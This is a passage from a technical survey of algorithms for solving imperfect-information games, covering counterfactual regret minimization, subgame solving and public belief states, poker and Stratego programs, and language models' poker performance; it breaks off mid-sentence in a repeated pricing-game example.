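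Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the game tree, using sequences of moves for one player and complete plans for the other. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, used sequences for both players, which makes the size of the linear program proportional to the size of the tree. I. V. Romanovskii had published an equivalent method in 1962, but few English-speaking researchers knew of it until the 1990s.

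The method needs perfect recall, because each information set must have a single sequence of the player's own moves leading to it. Without perfect recall the problem is NP-hard, as for the teams in the previous section. Koller and Megiddo showed that a player's best behaviour strategy may then require irrational probabilities.

Bowling and colleagues report that in 2005, Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used the sequence form to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified game with 3.94 million information sets after merging equivalent hands. Efficient methods for linear programs need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets, so they could not solve much larger games.

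### Learning from regret

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR. It simulates two players who play the same game repeatedly and adjust their strategies after each round. Its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of information sets.

A player's average regret is how much more they would have won per round by using the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, against everything the opponent actually did. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 has won g per round on average and neither player's average regret is more than ε. Then:

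- No strategy would have won player 1 more than g + ε per round against player 2's past play. Facing player 2's average strategy amounts to the same thing, so player 1 can't win more than g + ε against it.
- By the same reasoning for player 2, player 1's average strategy wins at least g − ε against anything.

If both players use their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating. The argument can use the same number g for both players only because one player's winnings are the other's losses.

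The averages must be taken over sequence weights. Suppose player 1 checks every king in one round and would call a bet, then in the next round bets every king but would have folded to a bet after checking. Player 1 checked kings only in the round when they would have called, so the average weights of "check" and "check, call" are both 1/2, and the correct calling probability is 1. Averaging the calling probabilities directly would give 1/2.

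Computing regret for every complete plan would bring back the problem of size. CFR instead keeps a separate regret for each action at each information set, which it works out from counterfactual values. The counterfactual value of action a at information set I is

v(I, a) = Σ π(h) u(h, a),

where the sum runs over the positions h in I. The factor π(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead to h, and u(h, a) is the player's average payoff from taking a there and then following their current strategy. The player's own probability of getting to I is left out on purpose. The calculation is counterfactual because it supposes that the player was trying to reach I.

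The regret for an action at an information set in one round is the action's value minus the average value of the player's current strategy there. CFR adds up these regrets over the rounds. It then uses a rule called regret matching, which chooses actions with probability proportional to their total regrets, ignoring negative totals. If no total is positive, it chooses each action with equal probability.

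### One update by hand

Suppose player 1 holds a queen, has checked and now faces a bet. In round 1, both players choose every action with probability 1/2. Player 2 holds a jack or a king. Each of these deals has probability 1/6, and player 2 bets half the time, so each position has π = 1/12.

Folding loses 1 in both positions, for a value of −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for a value of 0. Player 1's current strategy has the average of these two values, −1/12. Player 1 therefore has a regret of +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, and will always call in round 2.

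The same calculations at the other information sets lead player 2 to bet every jack and king after a check in round 2, so each position now has π = 1/6.

| Round | Value of folding | Value of calling | Value of current strategy | Total regret for folding | Total regret for calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/6 | 0 | −1/12 | −1/12 | +1/12 |
| 2 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 | −5/12 | +1/12 |

Player 1 also changes their opening in round 2 and bets every card. They therefore never check a queen, but the regrets after a check still change because counterfactual values leave out the probability of player 1's own earlier moves. Otherwise, CFR could never correct a bad reply at an information set that the player had stopped reaching.

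Always calling is not an equilibrium strategy, since player 1 should call with a queen between one-third and two-thirds of the time. As the rounds continue, player 2 will learn not to bluff against a player who always calls, and player 1's regret for folding will then rise.

### Why local regrets are enough

Regret matching keeps the regret at each information set small by choosing actions with probabilities proportional to their positive total regrets. In any round, the regrets at an information set add up to zero when weighted by these probabilities, so they also add up to zero when weighted by the positive totals. The sum of the squares of the positive totals therefore grows each round by at most the sum of the squares of that round's regrets. If payoffs span a range Δ and there are A actions, the total regret after T rounds is at most Δ√(AT), and the average regret per round is at most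 Δ√A/√T. Zinkevich and colleagues derive this from Blackwell's 1956 theorem, which also gave the uninformed player a strategy in the repeated games discussed earlier.

The other step is to show that small regrets at each information set mean a small regret overall. For example, player 1 could switch to "check, then call" with a queen in round 1. With every action at probability 1/2, checking is worth −1/12 at the opening and betting is worth 1/6, so the current strategy averages 1/24. The regret for checking is therefore −1/8, and the regret for calling afterwards is +1/12, as calculated above. Their sum, −1/24, equals the gain from switching, because always checking and calling with a queen breaks even and the current strategy earns 1/24.

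The gain from switching to any alternative strategy is a sum of local regrets, each multiplied by the probability that the strategy would make the moves leading to that regret's information set. That probability is at most 1, so a player's overall regret never exceeds the sum of their positive local regrets.

In Kuhn poker, where payoffs range from −2 to 2 and each player has six information sets, the guarantee is an average regret of at most 6 × 4 × √2/√T, or about 34/√T. Bringing this bound below 0.01 would take about 11.5 million rounds. The bound covers the worst case for any game of that size, and Zinkevich and colleagues report a much tighter one for poker.

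### Limit hold'em, from 2007 to 2015

Zinkevich and colleagues couldn't run CFR on all of limit hold'em, so they used an abstraction, which is a smaller game made by merging information sets or removing actions. In each betting round, they sorted hands into ten groups by the expected square of a hand's chance of winning once all the cards are out. Squaring favours hands that will become clearly good or clearly bad. A hand certain to end up with a 50% chance scores 0.25, while one equally likely to end up with a 90% or a 10% chance scores 0.41.

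The abstract game had 57 million information sets. Two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, produced a strategy very close to an equilibrium of that game. Its exploitability there, meaning how far it falls short of the game's value against the best possible opponent, was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The main weakness of abstraction is that an opponent who can tell the merged hands apart might win much more, even when the abstract game is solved almost perfectly.

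In 2015, Bowling and colleagues solved the full game, merging only hands that are equivalent by suit. Koller and Pfeffer had written in 1997 of solving full-scale poker that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so." The two obstacles were memory and time. Storing the regrets and strategies as 4-byte numbers would have taken 262 terabytes. Bowling's team rounded and compressed the numbers to less than 17 terabytes, which they kept on disk, and the final run needed only 10.9.

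To save time, they used CFR⁺, Oskari Tammelin's variant of CFR, which resets negative total regrets to zero after each round. In the queen example, the total regret for folding after round 2 is −5/12 under CFR and 0 under CFR⁺. Suppose player 2 then stops bluffing, so that folding beats calling by 1/6 per round. Player 1 keeps calling for three more rounds under CFR, until the total for folding becomes positive, but for only one more round under CFR⁺.

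The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each, or 900 core-years. After 1,579 rounds, the strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Bowling and colleagues chose 1 thousandth as the threshold for calling the game "essentially" solved. At that threshold, someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, using the best possible counter-strategy, would still have a 1-in-20 chance of not coming out ahead. They also showed that the dealer wins an average of 87.7 to 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand when both players play perfectly.

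The theory covers the average strategy, but in this run the players' current strategies were less exploitable, so the published solution uses those. Bowling and colleagues call the game weakly solved. The strategy does almost as well as possible from the start of a hand, but it may not fully exploit an opponent's mistakes, like the equilibrium strategies in Miltersen and Sørensen's examples.

### Faster rounds and better abstractions

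No-limit hold'em is still too large for this approach. Johanson calculated that ordinary CFR would need about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes of memory for the version with $20,000 stacks (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes). Programs for no-limit poker therefore combine abstraction with calculations during play. These have to finish in seconds, so the speed of each round of calculation matters.

CFR has been hard to speed up on graphics processors (GPUs), which work best when they do the same operation on a lot of data at once. A round of CFR consists of millions of tiny steps, many of which depend on earlier ones. Li and Huang (2026) observed in *GPU-CFR* that everything about a round except the numbers is known in advance for a given game. Their program translates the game tree once into flat lists, grouped by depth, and then repeats a fixed sequence of operations on them. On eight test games it was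 30 to 80 times faster than the fastest earlier GPU program. Most of the gain came from the new layout, since the program was 2 to 51 times faster than the earlier GPU program even when running on eight ordinary processor threads. The updates are unchanged, so Zinkevich and colleagues' guarantees still apply.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, split each round of the algorithm into seven stages and ran them partly in parallel on a single desktop machine. The tree had over a billion positions and was cut off at a fixed depth, where a neural network estimated the values. Each round took about 50 milliseconds, which allows only some hundreds of rounds in the few seconds a program has for a decision.

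Abstraction has also improved. The usual methods group hands by rank or by chance of winning a showdown, and both can miss differences that matter in play. Suppose three of the shared cards are hearts. A player with the ace of hearts and a two of spades has a weak hand but knows that the opponent can't have the best flush, which makes bluffing more attractive. Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, instead run CFR briefly on the unabstracted game and group hands that have similar average payoffs at each decision point. This works because the ranking of hands by average payoff settles long before the strategy does. After ten rounds, the ranking was almost the same as after 50,000.

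In the last betting round of no-limit hold'em, with 1,081 possible hands sorted into 50 groups, grouping hands after 50 preliminary rounds of CFR on the full game lowered exploitability by 22% compared with grouping by chance of winning. With 200 groups, the method did slightly worse than grouping by chance of winning after ten preliminary rounds, and needed 50 to do better. The largest gains, more than 80%, came in a variant where players compete on two sets of shared cards at once, so no single ranking describes a hand's strength. Because the preliminary rounds use the full game, the method suits parts of a hand better than the whole of no-limit hold'em.

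Programs can shrink a game further by letting the players forget earlier cards or bets. The abstract game then lacks perfect recall, and the guarantees for CFR no longer hold in general.

### Using the table without writing it down

All these methods avoid the table of complete plans. *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* (Farina, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows that an algorithm can instead use the table without writing it out.

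One approach starts from multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule for payoff tables. Each plan begins with a weight of 1. After each round, the player multiplies each plan's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small learning rate, and then chooses a plan with probability proportional to its weight. Applied directly to a game tree, the rule would have to update exponentially many weights.

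But a plan's loss is the sum of the losses from the sequences it uses, and exponentials turn sums into products. The weight of any plan is therefore the product of one number b for each of its sequences. In Kuhn poker, twelve such numbers determine the weights of all 27 of player 1's reduced plans. The total weight, which the player needs in order to turn weights into probabilities, also breaks into a product, with one factor for each card:

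b(bet) + b(check) × [b(check, fold) + b(check, call)].

At the start, every b is 1, so each factor is 3 and the total is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, the number of plans. Suppose that after some rounds b(check, call) for the queen has risen to 2, while the queen's other three numbers are still 1. The queen's factor is now 1 + 1 × (1 + 2) = 4. The factors for the jack and king cancel out, so Player 1 bets a queen with probability 1/4, checks and folds with probability 1/4, and checks and calls with probability 1/2.

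In a larger tree, these expressions are nested inside each other. The algorithm evaluates them once, from the ends of the tree to the start, and then calculates the probabilities from the start to the ends. Farina and colleagues proved that each round takes time proportional to the number of the player's sequences and produces exactly the same play as the rule would on the full table.

This lets researchers apply results about multiplicative weights in tables directly to game trees. For example, the guaranteed limit on regret now grows with the square root of the number of sequences in the longest plan, whereas the best earlier limits grew in proportion to that number. With a variant that predicts the next round's losses, the players' current strategies also converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, so averaging is unnecessary. The proof that they converge quickly assumes that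 the game has only one equilibrium, but Kuhn poker has more than one. Farina and colleagues say that CFR still performs best in most games in practice.

The size of the normal form is therefore an obstacle only to algorithms that must list the plans. The shortcut works because the payoffs come from a tree, in which plans share sequences and an algorithm can handle the choices for different cards separately. A table of the same size filled with unrelated numbers would not have this structure.

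Even with a tree, the shortcut doesn't make every calculation easy. It limits a player's regret for not having used one fixed plan throughout, but approximating a normal-form correlated equilibrium requires low swap regret, which is much slower to reach, as the previous section explained.

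## Why can the rest of a hand not be solved on its own?

Counterfactual regret minimization computes a strategy for the whole game in advance, and no-limit hold'em is far too large for that. Chess is too large as well, but a chess program can search forward from the current position because the best move depends only on that position.

When information is hidden, the rest of a hand cannot be solved on its own, because the right way to play from some point on can depend on the payoff a player could have got by acting differently earlier.

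### A coin with two prices

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a coin that is equally likely to land heads or tails and that only player 1 sees. Player 1 can sell the coin or play on. Selling gains player 1 0.5 if the coin shows heads and loses 0.5 if it shows tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side. Player 1 wins 1 if the guess is wrong and loses 1 if it is right.

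If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 sells heads and plays on with tails, for an average of 0.75. If player 2 always guesses tails, player 1 plays on with heads and sells tails, for an average of 0.25. If player 2 guesses heads with probability h, playing on is worth 1 − 2h with heads and 2h − 1 with tails. At h = 1/4 these are 0.5 and −0.5, the same as selling, so player 1 averages 0 whatever they do. At any other h, player 1 can average more than 0 by playing on with one side and selling the other.

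If the prices are swapped, so that selling heads loses 0.5 and selling tails earns 0.5, then by the same argument player 2 should guess heads with probability 3/4.

Player 2 guesses only when there has been no sale, so they never see either price paid. The coin and the payoffs for guessing are the same in both games, and so is player 2's belief. If player 1 plays on at all in equilibrium, they do so equally often with heads and tails, since otherwise player 2 would always guess the likelier side. At a belief of 1/2, every way of guessing is right half the time, so the guessing part of the game gives no reason to choose 1/4 over 3/4.

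In Kuhn poker, too, how often player 2 should call a bet with a queen depends on what player 1 could have got by checking a jack, even though player 1 has already bet and can no longer check.

Poker programmers use the word "subgame" more loosely than Selten did. Their subgame usually contains everything that can follow one history of public actions and public cards, with all the private cards the players might hold. A check in Kuhn poker, for example, starts a subgame with six possible starting positions, one for each deal.

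### Giving the opponent a way out

A program for a large game usually starts with a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and tries to improve it as the hand goes on. In Brown and Sandholm's example, player 2 can guess heads, guess tails or forfeit, a pointless option that gives player 1 one unit. In the blueprint, player 1 plays on with three-quarters of heads and half of tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, and guesses tails or forfeits a quarter of the time each. Player 1's best response is to sell heads for 0.5 and play on with tails for an average of 0.5. The value of the game is 0, so the blueprint's exploitability is 0.5.

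Trying to improve player 2's part in the obvious way, by assuming that player 1 has followed the blueprint, makes player 2 worse off. Under that assumption, the coin shows heads with probability 3/5, so player 2 should always guess heads. But player 1 doesn't have to follow the blueprint, and can now average 0.75 by playing on only with tails.

Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling published a safe method, re-solving, in 2014. It has three steps:

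- Work out what player 1 could get by playing on against the blueprint. Here that is 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails.
- Set up a small artificial game in which chance tosses the coin again, and player 1 may either take that amount or enter the guessing part.
- Solve the artificial game and use player 2's half of the solution.

Player 2 could always keep to the blueprint in the artificial game, so the solution to that game can't let player 1 gain by entering. The new strategy is therefore no more exploitable than the blueprint, but it may be no better. Any strategy that guesses heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time solves the artificial game, including the blueprint, which sometimes forfeits. Burch and colleagues mainly wanted to save memory by storing only the opponent's values at some point in the game and rebuilding the strategy from them when needed.

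Later methods change either the goal or the amounts that player 1 can take. The table applies them to the coin game.

| Method | Way out with heads | Way out with tails | Player 2 guesses heads | Most player 1 can average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | | | 1/2, with 1/4 forfeits | 1/2 |
| Trust the blueprint's beliefs | | | always | 3/4 |
| Re-solving | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Maxmargin | 0 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
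| Maxmargin with gifts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Re-solving with the true values | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Maxmargin, from a 2016 paper by Matej Moravčík and colleagues, calculates how much player 1 loses by playing on instead of taking the way out, for each side of the coin, and makes the smaller of the two losses as large as possible. Brown and Sandholm then added what they call gifts. If player 1 plays on with heads against the blueprint, they get 0 and give up a sale worth 0.5. Player 2 can therefore let heads become worth up to 0.5 in the guessing part without giving player 1 a reason to play on, and can concentrate on defending against tails.

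A program must not use the same gift in full in more than one subgame. Suppose that after player 1 plays on, a second, public coin toss sends the players to one of two identical guessing games. If player 2 re-solves only one of them, they can let player 1's heads be worth 1 in that game, because player 1 reaches it only half the time. If player 2 does this in both games, playing on with heads is worth 1, which is more than selling. Dividing the gift between the two games avoids this.

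The last row of the table is the most useful in practice. If player 2 knew what each side of the coin was worth in equilibrium, the way out would determine the right guess exactly. A program doesn't know these values, but it can estimate them much better than it can play. In a simplified hold'em game, Brown and Sandholm built an abstraction 0.02% the size of the full game. Perfect opponents could beat its two strategies by 112 and 21 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), yet the second player's advantage computed from the abstraction was 35 mbb, close to the true value of about 37. Using estimates gives up the guarantee that the result is no worse than the blueprint, but in their tests it usually lowered exploitability more than the strictly safe methods did.

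Trusting the blueprint's beliefs did surprisingly well in most of these tests, but in one hold'em variant it raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb. In the same game, a method that used estimates and gifts lowered exploitability from 41 to about 10 mbb.

Re-solving also helps when an opponent makes a bet that the blueprint doesn't include. Programs used to round such a bet to one they knew, treating 101 as 100, for example. Nested subgame solving instead adds the actual bet to the tree and solves the rest of the hand again, repeating this each time the opponent makes another bet outside the tree. In a test where the opponent could make one bet size that the program had left out, rounding was exploitable for 1,465 mbb and the best nested method for 119 mbb.

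### A referee who holds the cards

Players can also recover something like a chess position by tracking the probabilities of each other's cards. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain this with a game in which each player gets one of 52 cards and may fold, call or raise. Suppose a referee holds the cards and the players can't look at them. On each turn, the player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action at random using the probabilities for the card the player really has. Everyone can then update the probabilities of both players' cards by Bayes' rule.

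If players in the original game already know each other's strategies, this game is strategically the same, but nobody has any private information. A position, called a public belief state, consists of what everyone can see and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action.

In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has exactly one value. If chance deals the private cards with the probabilities in the state and the players continue from there, they are playing an ordinary finite zero-sum game, which has a single value by the minimax theorem. Without those probabilities, the position has no single value. In the coin game, if player 1 has played on and the coin shows heads with probability p, the position is worth −|2p − 1| to player 1, since player 2 guesses the more likely side.

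At p = 1/2 the position has only one value, 0, but player 2 can achieve it with any h. Heads may then be worth anything from −1 to 1 to player 1, as long as tails is worth the exact opposite. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues proved that the values of a player's separate hands always describe a straight line (or, with more hands, a flat surface) that touches the value curve and never goes below it. The curve in the coin game has a sharp peak at 1/2, so many such lines pass through that point. The line for h = 1/4 runs from −0.5 at tails to 0.5 at heads, matching the sale prices. If the prices are swapped, the correct line is a different one through the same peak.

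Knowing the beliefs therefore doesn't tell player 2 what to do. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues give an example using rock-paper-scissors with the stakes doubled whenever someone plays scissors. In equilibrium, both players play rock and paper with probability 2/5 each and scissors with probability 1/5. In the referee's version, player 2 hears player 1's probabilities before choosing. Every reply to them averages 0, so "always rock" is part of an equilibrium there. In the real game, player 1 would switch to paper to beat it.

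*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) calls this the non-correspondence problem and proves that a strategy taken from an equilibrium of the referee's game can be as exploitable as the worst strategy in the original game. The player who moves later can "slack off" because the earlier player has already announced their probabilities and can't change them to take advantage.

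Their remedy is regularization. Each player gets a small bonus for randomizing, at the other's expense, which leaves every position with just one equilibrium. The equilibrium of the referee's game then matches that of the original game, and shrinking the bonus brings it as close as one likes to a Nash equilibrium.

The coin game shows why this works. Let the bonus be 0.1 times the entropy of a player's choice, a standard measure of how random it is. In equilibrium, player 1 plays on slightly less often with heads than with tails, so player 2's belief in heads is 0.473 instead of 1/2. With the bonus, the best reply to that belief is to guess heads 25.4% of the time. If the prices are swapped, the belief is 0.527 and the best reply is to guess heads 74.6% of the time. The belief now depends on the prices, so player 2 can work out from it how often to guess heads, which was impossible when the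 belief was exactly 1/2.

Gravel, a 2026 search method, uses regularization in no-limit hold'em. It did significantly better than two earlier programs, ReBeL and Student of Games, against Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018. Gravel used a tenth of their training samples and 1/32 of their search budget.

### From DeepStack to Student of Games

*DeepStack* (2017) was the first program to beat professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em. On every turn, it re-solves the rest of the hand from the current public state. Between turns, it discards its strategy and keeps only a probability for each hand it could hold and a value for each hand its opponent could hold. It searches at most four actions ahead. Beyond that, neural networks estimate the value of each hand from the pot, the shared cards and both players' hand probabilities. This limit cuts the problem from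 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. Over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, it won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

DeepStack's developers trained its networks on randomly generated public belief states. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones, because most of the situations would never come up in play.

Brown and Sandholm's Libratus played four leading heads-up specialists in January 2017. It started from a blueprint and used nested subgame solving from the third betting round on. It won by 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands in 20 days. This was the harder test because the opponents specialized in this game and the match was longer.

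ReBeL, a program by Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, learns the values of public belief states by playing against itself and searching on every move, so it trains on situations that come up in play. In a game without hidden information, it reduces to something close to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. To deal with the non-correspondence problem, ReBeL stops its search at a random iteration and plays the strategy from that iteration. An opponent who doesn't know which iteration was chosen faces, on average, an equilibrium strategy. ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands, with much less built-in poker knowledge than its predecessors.

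*Student of Games* (2021) uses a single algorithm for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. In Leduc hold'em and a small version of Scotland Yard, its exploitability fell with more training and more search, as the theory predicts. The algorithm beat Slumbot by only about 7 mbb per hand.

### When nobody can list what everybody knows

All these programs depend on hold'em having few possible hands. A player can have only 1,326, and the two players together can have at most about 1.6 million combinations. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, a player has more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

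One shortcut is to guess the hidden information, search as if it were visible, and average the results over many guesses. A known fault of this approach is strategy fusion, where the average treats players as if they could see what is hidden. In the coin game, player 2 would guess heads in every search where the coin shows heads and tails in every search where it shows tails. On average, player 2 would seem to always guess right, although they can't tell the two cases apart. *MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) reduces this error by searching one tree shared by all the guesses. In Phantom Go, where players can't see each other's stones, this raised the win rate against a fixed set of opponents from 59% to 88%, though the method still doesn't aim at an equilibrium.

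*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) studies Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. A player may have to consider a million possible positions. All earlier search methods would need a much larger set, which can contain 10¹⁸ positions, because it also includes positions that the opponent might think the player considers possible, and so on. In one example, nine levels of "I think that you think" connect two positions that look unrelated.

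Their program, Obscuro, leaves out any position if it knows that the opponent knows that it knows the position is wrong. On each turn it does the following:

- It keeps a full list of the positions consistent with what it has seen, and samples at most a few hundred of them.
- It combines these with the tree from its previous turn and leaves out the positions ruled out as above.
- It computes an approximate equilibrium of this tree with a variant of counterfactual regret minimization, while adding promising branches. The ordinary chess engine Stockfish evaluates the new positions.
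- It picks a move at random from at most three candidates, and mixes at all only when its calculations suggest that this is safe.

Obscuro beat the top-ranked human 16–4 and won 97 of 100 games against other players. It scored 85% in 1,000 games against the best earlier program. It runs on ordinary consumer hardware.

The method isn't always sound in theory, since an omitted position could matter the way the sale prices do. Zhang and Sandholm tested a version of Obscuro that didn't recalculate some of its strategy for more distant possibilities. The full program scored 58% against it, so reasoning about those possibilities seems to help.

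### Ataraxos

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Much more expensive projects, including one that cost millions of dollars, had failed to master the game. Niemeijer could study the program between games, but it did not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, visitors played 40 games against it and won 2.

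Ataraxos starts with no knowledge of strategy and learns by playing against itself. Each player's best strategy depends on the other's, so simple self-play in games with hidden information often cycles through strategies without settling. Ataraxos reduces this cycling with regularization and with limits on how much its strategy changes at each step. It begins with strong regularization and large steps, then reduces both over time. When the researchers reduced the regularization too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first but stopped randomizing, which often made it easy to exploit and left it unable to learn much more.

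A separate neural network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game, Ataraxos uses it to sample possible arrangements of those pieces, plays each candidate move forward for up to 40 moves, and averages the estimated results. It then takes one more learning step, for this decision only, and picks its move at random according to the adjusted probabilities. The search took about 1.3 seconds per move.

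This avoids public belief states, but it predicts the opponent's pieces by assuming the opponent plays like Ataraxos, an assumption that failed in the coin game. Limiting the step keeps the damage small if the assumption is wrong.

Training took 16 GPUs for a week, plus 4 GPUs for four days to train the prediction network. It cost a few thousand dollars, about 1/500 of the computing cost of the earlier project, which didn't reach the level of top humans. The same design beat three top players at Barrage Stratego, a version with 8 pieces per side, and set records in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

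### Learning in the middle of a game

Ataraxos takes only one learning step per move because more steps might take it too far from the strategy it learned in training. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (August 2026), Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm let a program keep training during the game for as long as time allows. They protect the trained strategy in two ways.

One method re-solves the rest of the hand without writing out the artificial game. A small temporary network learns when the opponent would opt out of that game, and the main network trains only to the extent that the opponent would enter it. The program never has to list the possible positions, so their number doesn't matter.

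The other is a fixed anchor. The program pays a penalty for moving away from its original strategy, with strength η. If that strategy has exploitability ε and no payoff is larger than R, then after retraining on the whole game the exploitability is at most

ε + R√(4ε/η).

With R = 1 and η = 1, the exploitability of a strategy that starts at 0.0001 can't rise above about 0.02. If the program retrains on one subgame at a time, this guarantee holds for each subgame but not for the whole game, as in the coin example.

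In small games where Kubicek and colleagues could measure exploitability exactly, retraining improved weak strategies substantially but made the strongest ones slightly worse in two of three games. In a large version of Battleship, a program with retraining won over 80% of games against the same kind of program without it. The new methods also did better than the one-step search from Ataraxos in the large games, although the researchers didn't test them against Ataraxos itself.

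### Is search necessary?

For years, researchers thought ordinary self-play learning would fail in games with hidden information, and built special methods to replace it. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared the two over 7,000 training runs on five large games in which exploitability could still be computed exactly. The special methods, including deep-learning versions of counterfactual regret minimization, did no better than generic policy gradients, which simply make actions more likely when they turn out well.

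*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) identifies one reason why this kind of learning is noisy. Good players keep randomizing, so the result of a bluff depends on whether the opponent happened to call, and the usual training signal includes that luck. Fan and Farina average over the opponent's possible replies instead, which lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with well-tuned alternatives. Their program also beat Slumbot on average in no-limit hold'em, without any search during play.

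In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain policy gradients in a real-time strategy game where most of the map is hidden. After seven days of training on four GPUs, their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

This evidence shows that search isn't necessary for strong play. It is weaker evidence about exploitability, because nobody can compute that for no-limit hold'em or Generals.io, and a program can beat every opponent it has met and still have a weakness that someone could find. Search can also improve a program trained by self-play, as it did for Ataraxos.

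### Language models at the poker table

General language models know a lot of poker theory but play much worse than these programs. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports how the models did over 5,000 hands each against a program made by GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training software. That program had beaten Slumbot by 194 mbb per hand. In the March 2026 results, the best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb per hand. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 1,362, more than twice the 646 that a player loses by always folding.

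GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by mistaking two cards of different suits for a suited pair of cards. The models also randomized too little. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the flop only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know that a re-raise meant a strong hand. The benchmark doesn't penalize this because the company's program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the scores probably understate how exploitable the models are.

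*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave the models advice from a library of rules written by experienced players, choosing only the rules that fit the current situation. Against the same opponent, GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb per hand with an ordinary prompt and 57 with the library. Claude Opus 4.6's loss fell from 204 to 80. Stronger models have since replaced those used in both tests.

### Three or more players

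In a two-player zero-sum game, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy equally often from both seats can't lose on average against any opponent (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*). This guarantee does not hold with more than two players.

Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one chooses differently from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. If all three match, nobody pays. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing tails, but a player who chooses tails while the others choose heads loses 2 every time. Randomizing doesn't solve the problem, because the other two can agree to match each other. A player who tosses a coin then differs from them half the time and loses 1 on average. No strategy guarantees an average above −1, even though the rules are the same for every player.

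The methods in this section rely on the two-player guarantee. With three players, a public belief state may have several values, depending on which equilibrium the players follow. Re-solving is safe with two players because one player's loss is the other's gain, but a third player can profit from a change that leaves the second no better off. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues therefore limit their proofs to two-player zero-sum games.

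Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built in 2019 for six-player no-limit hold'em, still plays strongly while searching only a few moves ahead. Where the search stops, it lets each player choose among several ready-made strategies for the rest of the hand instead of assigning fixed values, so its plan has to hold up against opponents who may change their style. Over 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

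## Which dynamic model fits which situation, and where do these models fail?

A game tree is one way to describe a game that unfolds over time, but it is seldom the most practical for large games. The main models differ in whether the situation changes as people play, who observes what, and whether the modeller has to write out every possible course of play.

| Model | Does the situation change? | Who observes what? | Written-out tree? |
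|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated game | No, the payoff table stays the same | Usually everyone sees all past moves | No |
| Stochastic game | Yes, from state to state | Everyone sees the state | No |
| Extensive form | Yes | Information sets, for the player about to act | Yes |
| Partially observable stochastic game | Yes | Each player gets their own observations | No |
| Dec-POMDP | Yes | The same, but all players share one payoff | No |
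| Factored-observation stochastic game | Yes | Private and public observations, listed separately | No |

Several of these models are special cases of others. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats a repeated game as a stochastic game with one state, and a stochastic game as a partially observable stochastic game in which every player sees the state.

### The same table every week, or a changing one

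Suppose two shops each set a high or a low price every week. Each earns 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one shop sets a low price, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single week, a shop earns more with the low price whatever the other shop does.

If the shops expect to meet every week, each can charge the high price until the other cuts, and then go low forever. Let a payoff next week count γ times as much as one this week. Cutting the price earns 5 now and 1 a week afterwards, instead of 3 every week, so the threat holds if

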